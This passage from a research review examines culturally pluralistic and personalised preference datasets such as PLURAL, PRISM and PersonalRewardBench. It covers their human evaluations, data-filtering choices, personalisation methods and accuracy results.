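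Brazil is a harder test than India because its scores are further from the global average, so a model gains less there by becoming generally less Western. Training on PLURAL cut the error for Brazil by 6.7% and 6.0% on two Qwen models. These gains are small, but the researchers hadn't adjusted the training settings for Qwen.

### What the human evaluators judged

The researchers also recruited 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. One group compared the PLURAL models' answers with the original Llama's, and another compared them with answers from models trained on Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset. The table shows the estimated probability that an evaluator picked the PLURAL model's answer.

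| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

The two results for Brazil and the overall result against Community Alignment are not clearly better than chance. These figures probably also overstate the difference between the two models on everyday requests, because the researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the models' automated scores differed most.

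Evaluators chose the answer "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, which may not be the answer they preferred themselves. One Japanese evaluator described a society that values harmony, then added, "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity." The researchers also asked which answer better matched each evaluator's own values, but they left those results out because the sample was too small to represent a country. The sample was also skewed. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that PLURAL makes a model sound more typical of India or Japan, and no evidence about whether the pairs help a model predict what a particular person prefers.

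### Gender equality and other contested values

On average, training brought the models closer to the countries' scores on seven of GLOBE's nine dimensions. The match on humane orientation, which covers kindness and generosity, got worse, and the match on gender equality hardly changed.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that matching some countries' scores on gender equality conflicts with Llama's safety training. The model would have to give less egalitarian advice, such as favouring men for jobs, which its developers had trained it to avoid. This is plausible but untested. The models that wrote the triplets also have safety training, so they may have softened such arguments in the triplets themselves. Reading the gender triplets and repeating the experiment on a version of Llama without safety training would both help to check this.

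PLURAL deliberately keeps views that its researchers might find objectionable. If a respondent said that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains preferred responses that defend that position. Removing these responses would misrepresent what people told the interviewers and let a few researchers decide which opinions count. People who study disagreement also need both sides in the data.

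But the expansion prompt asks for "a convincing answer", so each survey choice becomes several paragraphs of persuasion, and training teaches a model to produce more of the same. If a developer used the pairs to build a chatbot for a whole country, a woman asking whether to apply for a job could be told to leave it to a man, even if she and many of her neighbours disagree. Agarwal and colleagues let others decide how to handle such values. That makes sense for a research dataset, but it doesn't justify training a public chatbot on the pairs as they stand.

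### National averages and stereotypes

In earlier work with the World Values Survey, *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) gave each of nine "cultures" a single answer to each of 50 questions instead of keeping individual respondents' answers. It defined cultures by language and, where it used two countries for a language, averaged their answers. Jordan and Iraq represented Arabic culture, and Mexico and Argentina represented Spanish culture. If half the respondents strongly agree with a statement and half strongly disagree, this method can record a neutral answer that nobody gave.

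To get more training data, the researchers had GPT-4 reword the questions while keeping the answers fixed. Fifty human raters scored the rewordings 4.6 out of 5 for similarity in meaning, but some changed the meaning. In one published example, a question about making one's parents proud becomes one about bringing them "vanity". The versions of GPT-3.5 trained on this data scored 8.1% higher on average than the original, in tests that mostly covered tasks such as detecting offensive language. The method didn't use preference pairs, and the main tests didn't measure whether people liked the models' answers.

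Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether this kind of training produces distinct cultural models. They trained Llama 3.1 separately for ten cultures and tried every version on every culture's offensive-language tests. For each culture, they divided the score of its own version by the best score any version achieved. This ratio averaged 0.76, so the version trained on Korean survey answers, for example, wasn't necessarily the best at judging Korean text. Adding short scenarios about local norms, such as how to treat elders at a formal gathering, raised the average to 0.89.

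Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone makes cultures look alike, but their measure can't show this directly, because ten identical models would all tie for the best score and get a perfect 1.0. Adding scenarios also helped the other two models they tried much less, raising Gemma's score from 0.81 to 0.83 and Qwen's from 0.92 to 0.94. Adding Wikipedia articles as well as scenarios brought Llama's score back down to 0.76. Scenarios may help, which supports writing them for PLURAL, but PLURAL's country models still ended up close together.

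PLURAL improves on these datasets by keeping each respondent's answers separate. Training one model on everyone from a country loses that advantage because it pools their answers. Most of the variation that Zhang and colleagues found was between people in the same country, so a chatbot that relies on nationality will often be wrong about the person using it.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a model risks stereotyping, but warn that ignoring national tendencies can erase real differences. The *Shared Task on Pluralistic Value Alignment Across China, Indonesia, and Sri Lanka* explicitly rejects the idea that a country has one fixed set of values, and scores models on how well they match people's varied judgments. PLURAL would support a similar approach, because a researcher could train a model to use a respondent's other answers as well as their country.

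### Role-played participants

Another way to create preference pairs without human judgements is to have a language model play the participant. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) did this with PRISM in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Their method learns a few basic scoring rules and combines them differently for each person, so it needs many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants rarely did.

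The researchers kept 2,262 controversial prompts and took one original response to each. A language model rewrote each response to suit a randomly chosen participant, and the original and the rewrite formed a pair. For each pair, GPT-4o used the profiles of 50 participants to predict which response each would prefer. It judged every pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first. This produced about 110,000 preferences.

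The profiles belong to real people, but GPT-4o guessed their preferences from details such as age and religion, and from what participants had written about their values and how a chatbot should behave. PRISM's survey showed that such general statements are an unreliable guide to preferences, so even a perfect reading of a profile could give the wrong label. PLURAL's models had an easier task, because they were given the respondent's answers to the questions behind each pair. Guessing such answers is hard. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), GPT-4o got only 33% to 54% right across three surveys, although newer models may do better.

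Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, compared role-played judgments with real people's preferences and found low and inconsistent agreement. When the model could also rate its certainty, agreement rose above 80% on the choices it rated most certain. Shenfeld and colleagues borrowed their prompt but asked only for A or B, so they couldn't exclude uncertain cases. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) still uses role-played preferences but asks for a probability, which it averages over both orders of the responses. A researcher can then drop uncertain pairs or use the probabilities as soft labels, though they are still a model's guesses.

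Shenfeld and colleagues justify the role-play by citing the high correlation with human preferences reported in *PERSONA* (2024). But the human annotators in that study were also told to answer as an assigned persona, not according to their own preferences. Both the model and the annotators were imagining someone else's preferences, so their agreement doesn't show that either was right.

The same problem affects the results on the PRISM profiles. After the method learned from ten role-played choices per user, its answers beat non-personalised ones 80.2% of the time, compared with 61.9% for answers that only followed the instructions each participant had written for a chatbot. But a language model also decided which answer won, so the test may mostly measure agreement with a model's prediction of what the participant would prefer.

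Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on 28 real volunteers, who preferred its answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time. The test used scoring rules learned from a different synthetic dataset about style, with traits such as length, formality and humour. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. The result is encouraging for personalising tone, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o can guess what a PRISM participant would prefer to read about abortion or immigration.

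## Filtering participants, prompts and pairs

Some survey participants click without reading, misunderstand the task or let go of the slider too early, so researchers filter the ratings before training on them. Filtering is risky on contested topics because a careless answer can look identical to an unusual opinion. If 19 people prefer a secular reply about bereavement and one prefers a religious reply, that one person may have misclicked or may be devout.

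### Consent

Kirk and colleagues admitted only adults who agreed that their PRISM data would become public under an ID number. Participants could withdraw their data for 14 days after submitting it. The researchers promise to remove the data of anyone who asks later, within 30 days of verifying the request, though they can't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

Consent protects participants, but it also affects who takes part and what they discuss. Someone who has secretly left a strict religious community has more to lose from being recognised than someone with conventional views, so they may decline to take part or avoid sensitive subjects. The dataset can't show how often this happened.

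### Attention checks

A good attention check has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the participant's opinions. In one check used for Community Alignment, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project. One response was an essay, and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Conservatives and liberals who read the screen should find this check equally easy to pass.

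Zhang and colleagues gave each annotator ten training tasks, and 9.4% of these tasks were attention checks. They removed anyone who failed two or more. Each person got about one check on average, so there can't have been many who had the chance to fail two, and someone clicking at random would pass a single check a quarter of the time. They also held back each group of 500 annotators until the group had passed 85% of its checks. With one check per person, a group could meet that standard even if 75 members failed.

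Written explanations were probably more useful for identifying careless individuals. Annotators explained every choice during training and 28% of their choices afterwards, and auditors graded samples of the explanations. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them. They removed more than 350 people in total, and the published dataset contains 3,603.

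This check is less neutral than the science essay because annotators in every country had to write their explanations in English. A thoughtful annotator with weak English could get a low grade, and one who used AI to translate their own reasons could appear to have cheated.

How strictly to filter participants depends on how many are careless. *Users as Annotators* (2025) simulated users with different levels of attention, removed the least attentive and trained models on the remaining users' data with DPO. Strict filtering worked better when many users were careless. When most were attentive, removing a small share was enough, and removing more risked leaving too little data.

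### Spotting careless people by their disagreement

Some methods try to identify careless annotators by comparing their answers with other people's. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three such methods on subjective tasks and found that they can remove honest people with minority opinions. Careless people often answered less randomly than honest ones, because some give the same answer every time. This contradicts the assumption behind these methods. With most of the methods, removing more people narrowed the range of opinions without improving the detection of careless annotators. The methods worked best when they removed very few people.

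It is therefore safer to filter out participants for mechanical response patterns than for unpopular answers. In PRISM, a researcher could look for people who left most sliders at the starting position of 50, and that pattern isn't evidence of their political views.

*NUTMEG* (2025) uses disagreement more carefully, by allowing different groups of annotators to have different answers. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, and worked about equally well for majority and minority groups. But it needs enough minority annotators on each item to tell a shared view from an accidental click. Most PRISM prompts have only one judge, so neither kind of method works on them directly. Community Alignment's shared prompts are more suitable, although they avoid politics.

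### AI-written answers

If participants let a chatbot answer for them, the data records the chatbot's preferences. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants not to do this, explained why their own words mattered, and warned that they wouldn't pay anyone who did. The researchers didn't use software to prevent it.

To check the results, one of the researchers read 100 randomly chosen texts by participants and judged that none came from AI. An automatic detector gave 11 of the 46 longest texts a score above 1%, and a second researcher judged that people had written those too. If the researchers can recognise AI writing, finding none in 100 is consistent with up to about 3% of the texts being AI-written. Both checks cover only the texts, so they would miss a participant who wrote their own prompt and then asked a chatbot which response to rate highest.

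Using the detector as a filter would have introduced new errors. It rated one participant's complaint that a dinner suggestion ignored other countries' food traditions as 88% likely to be AI-written, but the researchers were confident that a person had written it.

### Incomplete and sensitive records

Dropping failed and slow responses meant that PRISM participants didn't have to rate empty boxes, but it also left fewer pairs involving unreliable models. Attacks on the website on two days interrupted some conversations, and most of the affected participants returned hours or days later. The researchers warn that data from these conversations may differ from the rest. The effect on pairs is probably small, because each pair compares two ratings from the same turn.

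Before publication, Kirk and colleagues used software to look for personal information. It flagged 167 texts that participants had written, but a manual check found no personal information in them. The software searched for phone numbers and email addresses, so it would miss a story that neighbours could recognise, such as a dispute at the only mosque in a small town. Deleting such stories would protect people better but remove context that explains the participants' ratings.

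They also ran a tool that detects hateful, violent or sexual content, and published its flags without deleting anything. The tool flagged 1.7% of participants' prompts and 0.2% of models' responses. A developer building a public chatbot might reasonably exclude the flagged conversations. If someone studying disagreement about immigration excluded them, they would lose some of the most hostile participants and make the public look more moderate than it is.

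### Balanced subsets

PRISM's balanced subset keeps 1,246 of the 1,396 people who talked to the models. Everyone in it has the same number of conversations of each type, so differences in the mix of types can't be mistaken for differences in taste. But the people left out may differ from the rest in age or experience with computers.

Community Alignment's balanced subset reduces the overrepresentation of some groups. Men make up 69% of the full Indian sample and 54% of the balanced one, which keeps 775 of 1,192 people. Across all five countries, balancing leaves out 39% of annotators. A researcher who needs more data could instead keep everyone and give less weight to people from overrepresented groups.

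Balancing groups can't make the people in a group typical of it. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Those who finished may be more comfortable with technology than most people their age, and giving them more weight would not correct this.

Balancing on some characteristics can also change others. Zhang and colleagues made a second balanced subset from people who had completed at least ten conversations, which is useful for personalisation. It uses the same targets for age, gender and ethnicity as the first subset, but 13.5% of its American members call themselves somewhat right-leaning, compared with 9.1% in the first. In Brazil, 23% have no more than a secondary education, compared with 16%. Requiring a minimum number of conversations can therefore alter the political and social mix.

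### The PersonalRewardBench pipeline

Ryan and colleagues used three filters to build PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models without knowing which models wrote them. The table shows how much data remained after each step.

| Step | PRISM pairs | PRISM people | Chatbot Arena pairs | Chatbot Arena people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
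| Original data | 68,371 (see below) | 1,396 | 33,000 | 13,383 |
| Keep people with at least five pairs | 52,580 | 1,294 | 10,092 | 1,004 |
| Keep personalisable prompts and responses | 26,663 | 734 | 3,927 | 353 |
| Remove pairs on which all LLM judges agree | 16,705 | 720 | 1,338 | 131 |

The first PRISM figure, 68,371, is the number of rated responses, not pairs, so dividing 52,580 by it doesn't give the share of pairs that survived the first filter. The counts also don't show when the researchers removed pairs with close ratings. The paper gives the final number of PRISM users as 720 in some places and 723 in others. The total of the training, validation and test groups is 723.

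The benchmark includes only people with at least five pairs, because it needs both context pairs and target pairs from each person. This filter removed only 7% of people from PRISM, where participants were paid to hold several conversations, but 92% from Chatbot Arena, where most visitors cast a few votes and left. The remaining Arena users are enthusiasts, whose tastes may not match those of casual visitors. The benchmark also can't measure how well a method works for new users, who have given only two or three pairs.

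**Personalisable prompts.** Many prompts leave no room for taste, such as requests to sort a list of numbers, translate a sentence into German or answer a trick question meant to test the model. Ryan and colleagues wanted to remove these. They kept creative requests, matters of opinion, and explanations that could vary in depth or emphasis, such as a summary of the Bible. The two responses also had to differ in more than accuracy or trivial wording. The instructions summarise these criteria in one question: "Could two completely reasonable people disagree on which of these responses is better?"

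GPT-4o-mini applied the test. The researchers labelled 100 Chatbot Arena examples by hand. They set aside 50 for testing and used some of the others to choose worked examples for the model's prompt, which raised its accuracy from 77% to 83%. On 50 examples, a gain of six points is about three more correct answers, and the true accuracy with the new prompt could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%. All the labelled examples came from Chatbot Arena, where people often ask about software, so the model's accuracy on PRISM's questions about religion and politics is unknown.

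The rule about refusals matters most for contested topics. Under the instructions, a pair is generally unsuitable if one response refuses a request and the other answers it, unless reasonable people could disagree about whether to refuse. A pair about abortion should pass, since people disagree about whether a chatbot should give a view on it. But GPT-4o-mini is used to judge whether such disagreement is reasonable, and wrongly rejecting a pair would remove evidence about which subjects people want chatbots to avoid.

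This filter also removed 560 of the 1,294 PRISM participants, far more than the filter designed to remove participants. This is surprising because someone with six conversations should usually have a few left after losing half of them. Participants in the final benchmark have an average of 5.4 conversations each, close to the 5.7 in the original data. They therefore seem to have needed about five suitable conversations to stay in, although the paper describes no such rule. If so, a participant who asked two factual questions could be removed, along with all their conversations about euthanasia or immigration.

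Filtering out half the participants makes small groups harder to study. If filtering removed PRISM's 31 Muslims and 5 Hindus at the same rate as everyone else, only about 15 Muslims and 2 Hindus would remain. Researchers can use the survey profiles to check how the remaining participants differ from those removed.

The last filter used five LLM judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-72B and two versions of Llama. Each judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers removed pairs on which all five agreed. They aimed to drop pairs in which one response is plainly broken or the participant chose a nonsensical answer by mistake or as a joke.

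The paper describes the rule as removing cases where all five models agree "(100% accurate)". This could mean it removed only pairs where every judge agreed with the participant. But catching mistakes and jokes also requires removing pairs where every judge disagreed with the participant, and the risk to minority views comes from removing those pairs.

### What the unanimity filter does to minority views and test scores

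Removing trivial pairs makes sense for a test of personalisation, because knowing who is judging doesn't help predict their preference when one answer breaks off mid-sentence. Unlike a high tie threshold, the unanimity filter can remove such pairs while keeping pairs of good answers with similar ratings.

However, unanimous judges can be wrong about a particular person. Suppose a grieving participant prefers a reply that promises a reunion in heaven, and every judge picks the reply that recommends a support group. The filter would treat this sincere choice as a mistake. The judges may also share a bias. If they favour the secular values that Zhang and colleagues found in models' own answers, the filter will remove more choices from religious and traditional participants than from others. Using two versions of Llama also makes the five votes less independent.

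A researcher can often tell a sincere view from a slip by looking at the rest of the person's data, because slips shouldn't follow a theme. If someone repeatedly prefers religious answers that every judge rejects, across conversations about work, marriage and death, those pairs are some of the most useful in the dataset for learning about that person.

The filter also lowers the scores of the judges that do the filtering. Suppose all five judges agree with the participant on 35 of 100 pairs, all five disagree with the participant on 5, and they split on the other 60. A judge that agrees with the participant on half of the split pairs gets 65 of the 100 right. After the filter removes the 40 unanimous pairs, its accuracy falls from 65% to 50%, although its judgments haven't changed.

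This affects the benchmark's results, because Ryan and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini and one of the Llama judges on the filtered pairs. They compared the Llama judge with reward models that were not used in the filtering and were trained on unfiltered data, so some of the reward models' advantage may come from the filter. Scoring every model on both the 26,663 pairs before the last filtering step and the 16,705 left after it would show how much.

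Removing obvious pairs also leaves a larger share of close calls, on which people are less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated earlier comparisons three days later, without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices of a "slightly better" response were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" choices. A low score on a filtered benchmark may therefore be partly due to participants' inconsistency.

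### Filters that keep agreement

Other researchers do the opposite and keep only the pairs on which models agree with the label. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) generated pairs of transcripts in which AI agents helped customers with tasks such as rebooking a flight. They told the agent to behave better in one transcript than in the other, for example by being warm instead of cold, and labelled the pair accordingly. They then had two language models check each pair and dropped it if either model disagreed with the label.

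In a sample of 150 pairs, the labels matched the majority of three human judges 73.3% of the time. Among the 104 pairs that passed both checks, they matched 84.6% of the time. The labels of the 46 discarded pairs therefore matched the human majority only about half the time, so the filter removed a lot of noise. Nearly all the improvement came from the first model. The second removed ten more pairs, and the human majority agreed with the label on eight of them.

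*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) goes further and reverses a label when two reward models disagree with it. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. With a single weaker reward model, the figures fell to 69% and 57%, so the result depends heavily on the filter's quality.

These methods suit tasks on which most people would give the same answer, such as judging which of two agents was friendlier, but they are dangerous for personalised data. If a participant prefers an answer opposing immigration and the models rate the other answer higher, reversing the label would record the opposite of that person's view. Other people's agreement wouldn't show that the new label was right. Only the participant can confirm their preference, so asking them to judge doubtful pairs again is a better check than asking more models.

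Where that isn't possible, a researcher can mark suspect pairs instead of deleting them, and report results with and without each filter.

| Filter | Purpose | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Protects participants | People with risky views stay away |
| Attention checks | Remove careless participants | Too few checks miss them; English explanations penalise weak writers |
| Comparison with other people's answers | Finds unreliable participants | Removes honest minorities |
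| Ban on AI-written answers | Keeps the preferences human | Detectors flag genuine writing |
| Removal of offensive text | Makes the data safer for training | Hides hostile views |
| Balanced subsets | Correct an uneven sample | Lose data and can shift politics or education |
| Minimum number of pairs | Leaves enough data to learn from and test on | Favours committed users |
| Personalisable prompts | Remove questions with one right answer | A model decides which disagreements are reasonable |
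| Removal of unanimous pairs | Drops trivial pairs and slips | Drops sincere minority choices and lowers the judges' scores |
| Keeping or reversing labels by model agreement | Reduces noise | Replaces a person's view with the models' |

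## Training and testing personalised models on the pairs

After filtering the pairs, researchers can train a model to predict what each participant will prefer. Most people share some preferences, such as liking answers that make sense, so a model can score well on unseen pairs without having learned anything about individuals. To measure personalisation, a researcher has to test the model on pairs that were not in its training data in any form, and compare the result with that of a model given no information about who is judging.

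### Splitting the data

Ryan and colleagues split PersonalRewardBench twice. They first divided the participants into 40% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 50% for testing, which gave 280, 65 and 378 people in PRISM. Each group has a similar mix of people with many pairs and people with few. Because the test participants are separate, the benchmark measures how well a method adapts to someone new.

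They then put each person's conversations in time order. The first 50% of the pairs are context pairs, the next 20% are used to check what the model has learned from them, and the final 30% are target pairs. A participant with 22 pairs, the PRISM median, would have about 11, 4 and 7 pairs in the three groups.

Splitting the pairs at random between context and target would leak information. Suppose Ana asks about refugees, rates answer A the highest of four, and continues the conversation. Each pair from a later turn includes the conversation so far, which contains A but not B, C or D. If a second-turn pair is in the context and the first-turn pair of A and B is in the target, the context reveals that A won. A model could learn that the answer in the history always won, and so predict three of the six first-turn pairs correctly without knowing anything about Ana's tastes.

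A random split can also make the task too easy by putting turns from the same conversation in both the training and test sets. A model trained on Ana's preference for a sympathetic answer about refugees in the second turn can guess her preference in the third. That doesn't show whether it could predict her preferences in her next conversation, which might be about a family quarrel.

Splitting the pairs by time prevents both problems if the cuts fall between conversations. A cut at exactly half of the pairs could split a conversation, so it is safer to move it to the nearest gap between conversations. Splitting by time also matches real use, because a chatbot can learn only from what a user has already done. Ryan and colleagues split by time to avoid leakage, but they don't report how much a random split would have raised the scores.

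Many people judged the same responses in Community Alignment, so a model could learn during training which response most people chose and repeat that choice in the test. Testing on prompts kept out of training avoids this.

Some methods can't handle new people because they learn separate parameters for each participant during training. Researchers can test these methods only on later conversations with the same participants. Such a test suits a company with long-term customers, but it doesn't show how well the method would serve new people.

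### What each method does with the context pairs

**Group Preference Optimization (GPO)** uses the context pairs as worked examples. A language model first converts each pair and its prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text. A small neural network then takes the embeddings and labels of one person's context pairs, plus the embedding of an unlabelled pair, and predicts the missing label. Researchers train the network on the training participants' data. For a new participant, they supply that person's context pairs without training the network further.

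**Variational Preference Learning (VPL)** summarises the context pairs as a hidden vector, a short list of numbers that represents the person's tastes. One network estimates the vector from the pairs, along with how uncertain the estimate is, and a reward model uses the vector to score each response. During training, the vector varies at random within the range of uncertainty, which makes the model less likely to rely too heavily on a few pairs, while testing uses the best estimate.

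**PAL** (Pluralistic Alignment Framework) describes each person as a mixture of prototypes, which are typical sets of tastes that the model learns from the data. Suppose one prototype scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, while another scores A at 0 and B at 3. For someone who is 80% the first prototype and 20% the second, A scores 1.6 and B scores 1.4, so the model predicts that they will prefer A. For someone who is 50% each, A scores 1 and B scores 2, so it predicts B.

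Ryan and colleagues tested PAL with two prototypes, so the model reduced each person's tastes to a single number. A model like this can't represent two independent differences between people, such as preferred answer length and views on immigration.

**CoPL** (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) predicts a person's preferences from those of people with similar tastes, as film recommendation systems do. It builds a network that links each person to the responses they preferred and, by a different kind of link, to the ones they rejected. Information passes along the links, so two people who never judged the same response can still influence each other's predictions through a third person who overlaps with both. For a newcomer, the method averages the vectors of connected users, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices match the newcomer's actual ones.

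CoPL only works if people judge some of the same responses. Choi and colleagues tested it on 10,000 simulated users, who each judged at least eight pairs on average from a pool of 25,993, so about three users judged each pair. CoPL beat other personalised methods, including VPL and PAL, but the conditions were favourable because the users came from two or four groups that each cared about one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Community Alignment would suit CoPL better than PRISM because its participants share prompts, whereas PRISM's network of users and responses would break into many small pieces.

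**SynthesizeMe**, the method that Ryan and colleagues developed, produces a written prompt instead of a list of numbers. It has three steps:

1. A language model guesses which response in each context pair the person preferred and explains why. The method keeps only explanations that led to a correct guess. It repeats this ten times and chooses the set of explanations that best predicts the person's checking pairs.
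2. The language model turns those explanations into a persona, a short description of the person's tastes.
3. The method searches for the context pairs that are most useful as examples when combined with the persona.

An LLM judge then reads the persona and examples and predicts the person's other choices. The user could read and correct a persona, unlike a vector, but the persona may still be wrong. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched what the PRISM participant had written about their ideal chatbot. When the largest model they tried wrote the personas, GPT-4o-mini judged 56% a strong match for the right person, but also judged 46% to 47% a strong match for a randomly chosen participant.

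### Accuracy on PRISM

Ryan and colleagues compared most of these methods using Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often each method predicted the participant's preference on the PRISM target pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no personal information | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| LLM judge with demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
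| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe persona | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe examples | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| GPO | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| PAL | 56.8% | 54.2% | Not tested |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% | Not tested |
| Pooled reward model fine-tuned on PRISM | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| The same, with SynthesizeMe personas | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

The margin of error is about 1.2 points for the judges and GPO, and about 1.7 for the other methods.

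Demographic details such as a participant's age, gender and country helped the smallest judge but not the largest. Examples of the participant's past choices raised the largest judge's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while the persona summary alone didn't help. This suggests that the examples contained details that the summary left out.

The pooled reward model did best, even though it had no information about who was judging. But it also had far more training data. Ryan and colleagues trained it on 43,532 pairs from the unfiltered dataset, including the test participants' context pairs, whereas the training participants in the filtered benchmark have only about 6,500 pairs, assuming an average number each. The result therefore shows that learning what PRISM participants generally like helped more than the personalised methods' use of a small amount of individual data, but it doesn't show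 that pooling is better than personalising.

The last two rows give a fairer comparison because both models trained on the same pairs. Adding personas changed accuracy by −1.2 to +0.5 points, and every change was within the margin of error. However, about 40% of the training entries had no persona because the person had supplied too little data, and these missing personas may have weakened the effect.

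More pairs from the same person don't necessarily help either. On Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each extra context pair, but on PRISM it didn't rise in the same way. Ryan and colleagues suspect this is because PRISM participants held only five or six conversations, so extra pairs usually came from a longer discussion of the same topic. In a survey designed for personalisation, twelve short conversations per participant might therefore be more useful than six long ones.

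### How accurate could a model be?

Even a perfect model can't predict every choice, because people are inconsistent. Dong and colleagues treat the rate at which people repeat their choices as the maximum accuracy possible, and doubt that this rate exceeds 90%. They base that number on a guideline for questionnaires, which uses a different statistic from the repeat rate.

The true ceiling can also be higher than the repeat rate. Suppose a participant chooses answer A 80% of the time. If we ask her twice, she will make the same choice both times 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But a model that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time.

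In the small test of repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people also gave the same answer 68% of the time. If every pair were like the one above, the ceiling would be 80%. But people would also repeat 68% of their choices if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and picked at random on the rest. A perfect model would then be right only 68% of the time. Assuming that people don't remember their first answers, the repeat rate alone puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%.

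PRISM-X provides another estimate, from participants who both rated and ranked the same four conversations. Their highest-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials, and their ratings and rankings agreed on about 78% of all pairs of conversations. Participants made these judgments minutes apart and judged whole conversations, so the results don't give a ceiling for PersonalRewardBench, where people judged single responses.

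The potential gain from personalisation depends on this uncertain ceiling. If a pooled model scores 64%, personalisation can add at most 4 points with a ceiling of 68%, but up to 16 with a ceiling of 80%. Researchers could estimate the ceiling by showing each participant a few of their earlier pairs again on another day.

### Results when people disagree more

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong and colleagues tested eight methods on three datasets with very different levels of disagreement. One contains five real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The annotators mostly agreed, and a majority vote matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time. Almost every method, personalised or not, scored about the same on this dataset.

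The other two datasets use simulated users. In one, the users have opposing tastes by design, such as a preference for simple or expert explanations. When users disagreed strongly, methods differed by up to 36%. The best method overall was a shared reward model that learns a vector for each user. It beat separate models for each user by up to 6%, probably because it could learn from everyone's pairs.

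Average accuracy hid poor predictions for people with unusual tastes. One of the eight simulated users in the third dataset agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A pooled model predicted this user's preferences poorly, a separate model predicted them well, and the shared model with user vectors only partly succeeded. A method can therefore raise average accuracy while still skewing its predictions for minorities towards the majority's preferences. Reporting accuracy for each person, or at least for those who most often disagree with the majority, would reveal this.

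Training a reward model on one person's preferences may also make it worse at recognising dangerous answers. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that could already judge safety and reasoning, and trained it further on individual users' pairs. Its scores on a standard test of those abilities fell by up to 20% after training on the simulated datasets, but barely changed after training on the Reddit summaries.

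These experiments probably overstate what PRISM data can support, because the simulated users never contradict themselves and had plenty of data. Given 30 to 300 pairs from a new user, GPO came close to the accuracy of a model trained on all of that user's data, but half of the PRISM participants in the benchmark have 22 pairs or fewer. All these tests measured how well reward models predict choices, not whether anyone liked the resulting responses.

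### Testing the responses on the same people

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to train two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One was an ordinary DPO model trained on the pooled pairs. The other also learned a vector for each participant, which is as long as ten words and is placed before the prompt. Each vector is a weighted mix of components shared by all participants, similar to the prototypes in PAL.

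The training penalty for the personalised model combines two versions of the DPO penalty:

penalty = α × (penalty using the participant's vector) + (1 − α) × (penalty using a generic vector)

A higher α puts more weight on individual differences. The generic vector captures what people have in common, so the model can use it for someone new.

In September 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, compared these two models with the original Llama and with a Llama model whose prompt included information about the participant. That information was either their demographics or a profile GPT-4o had written from their demographics, conversations and ratings. Participants didn't know which model was which. They talked to all four about the same three kinds of topic as in PRISM, plus their emotional wellbeing, which wasn't in the training data.

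| Model | Favourite response to the opening prompt | Rating compared with original Llama (0 to 100) | Weekly price compared with original Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with participant vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled pairs | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on PRISM clearly produced responses that people liked more, even two years later and on a new topic. But most of the benefit came from pooled training. When participants favoured one of the two trained models, they chose the personalised one 53% of the time. Its rating was only 1.5 points higher, and the differences in favourite responses and prices were borderline statistically significant.

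Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalised, because people with different tastes ask different questions. If most people who ask for prayers like warm, devout answers, a pooled model can learn to give such answers to prompts about prayer without information about the user. Participants who returned to their old topics would then benefit without a vector of their own. Changed tastes are a less likely explanation, since 92% agreed that their 2023 description of an ideal chatbot still represented their preferences.

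Response length explains part of the benefit of training. The trained models' first responses averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original Llama and 262 for the models with personal information in the prompt. Each extra 100 characters raised a response's odds of being the favourite by 57%. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a clear advantage over the original, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. Length also explains much of the poor performance of the models with personal information in the prompt. That result may not apply to the best current chatbots, because the experiment used small open models and simple prompts.

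### Flattery

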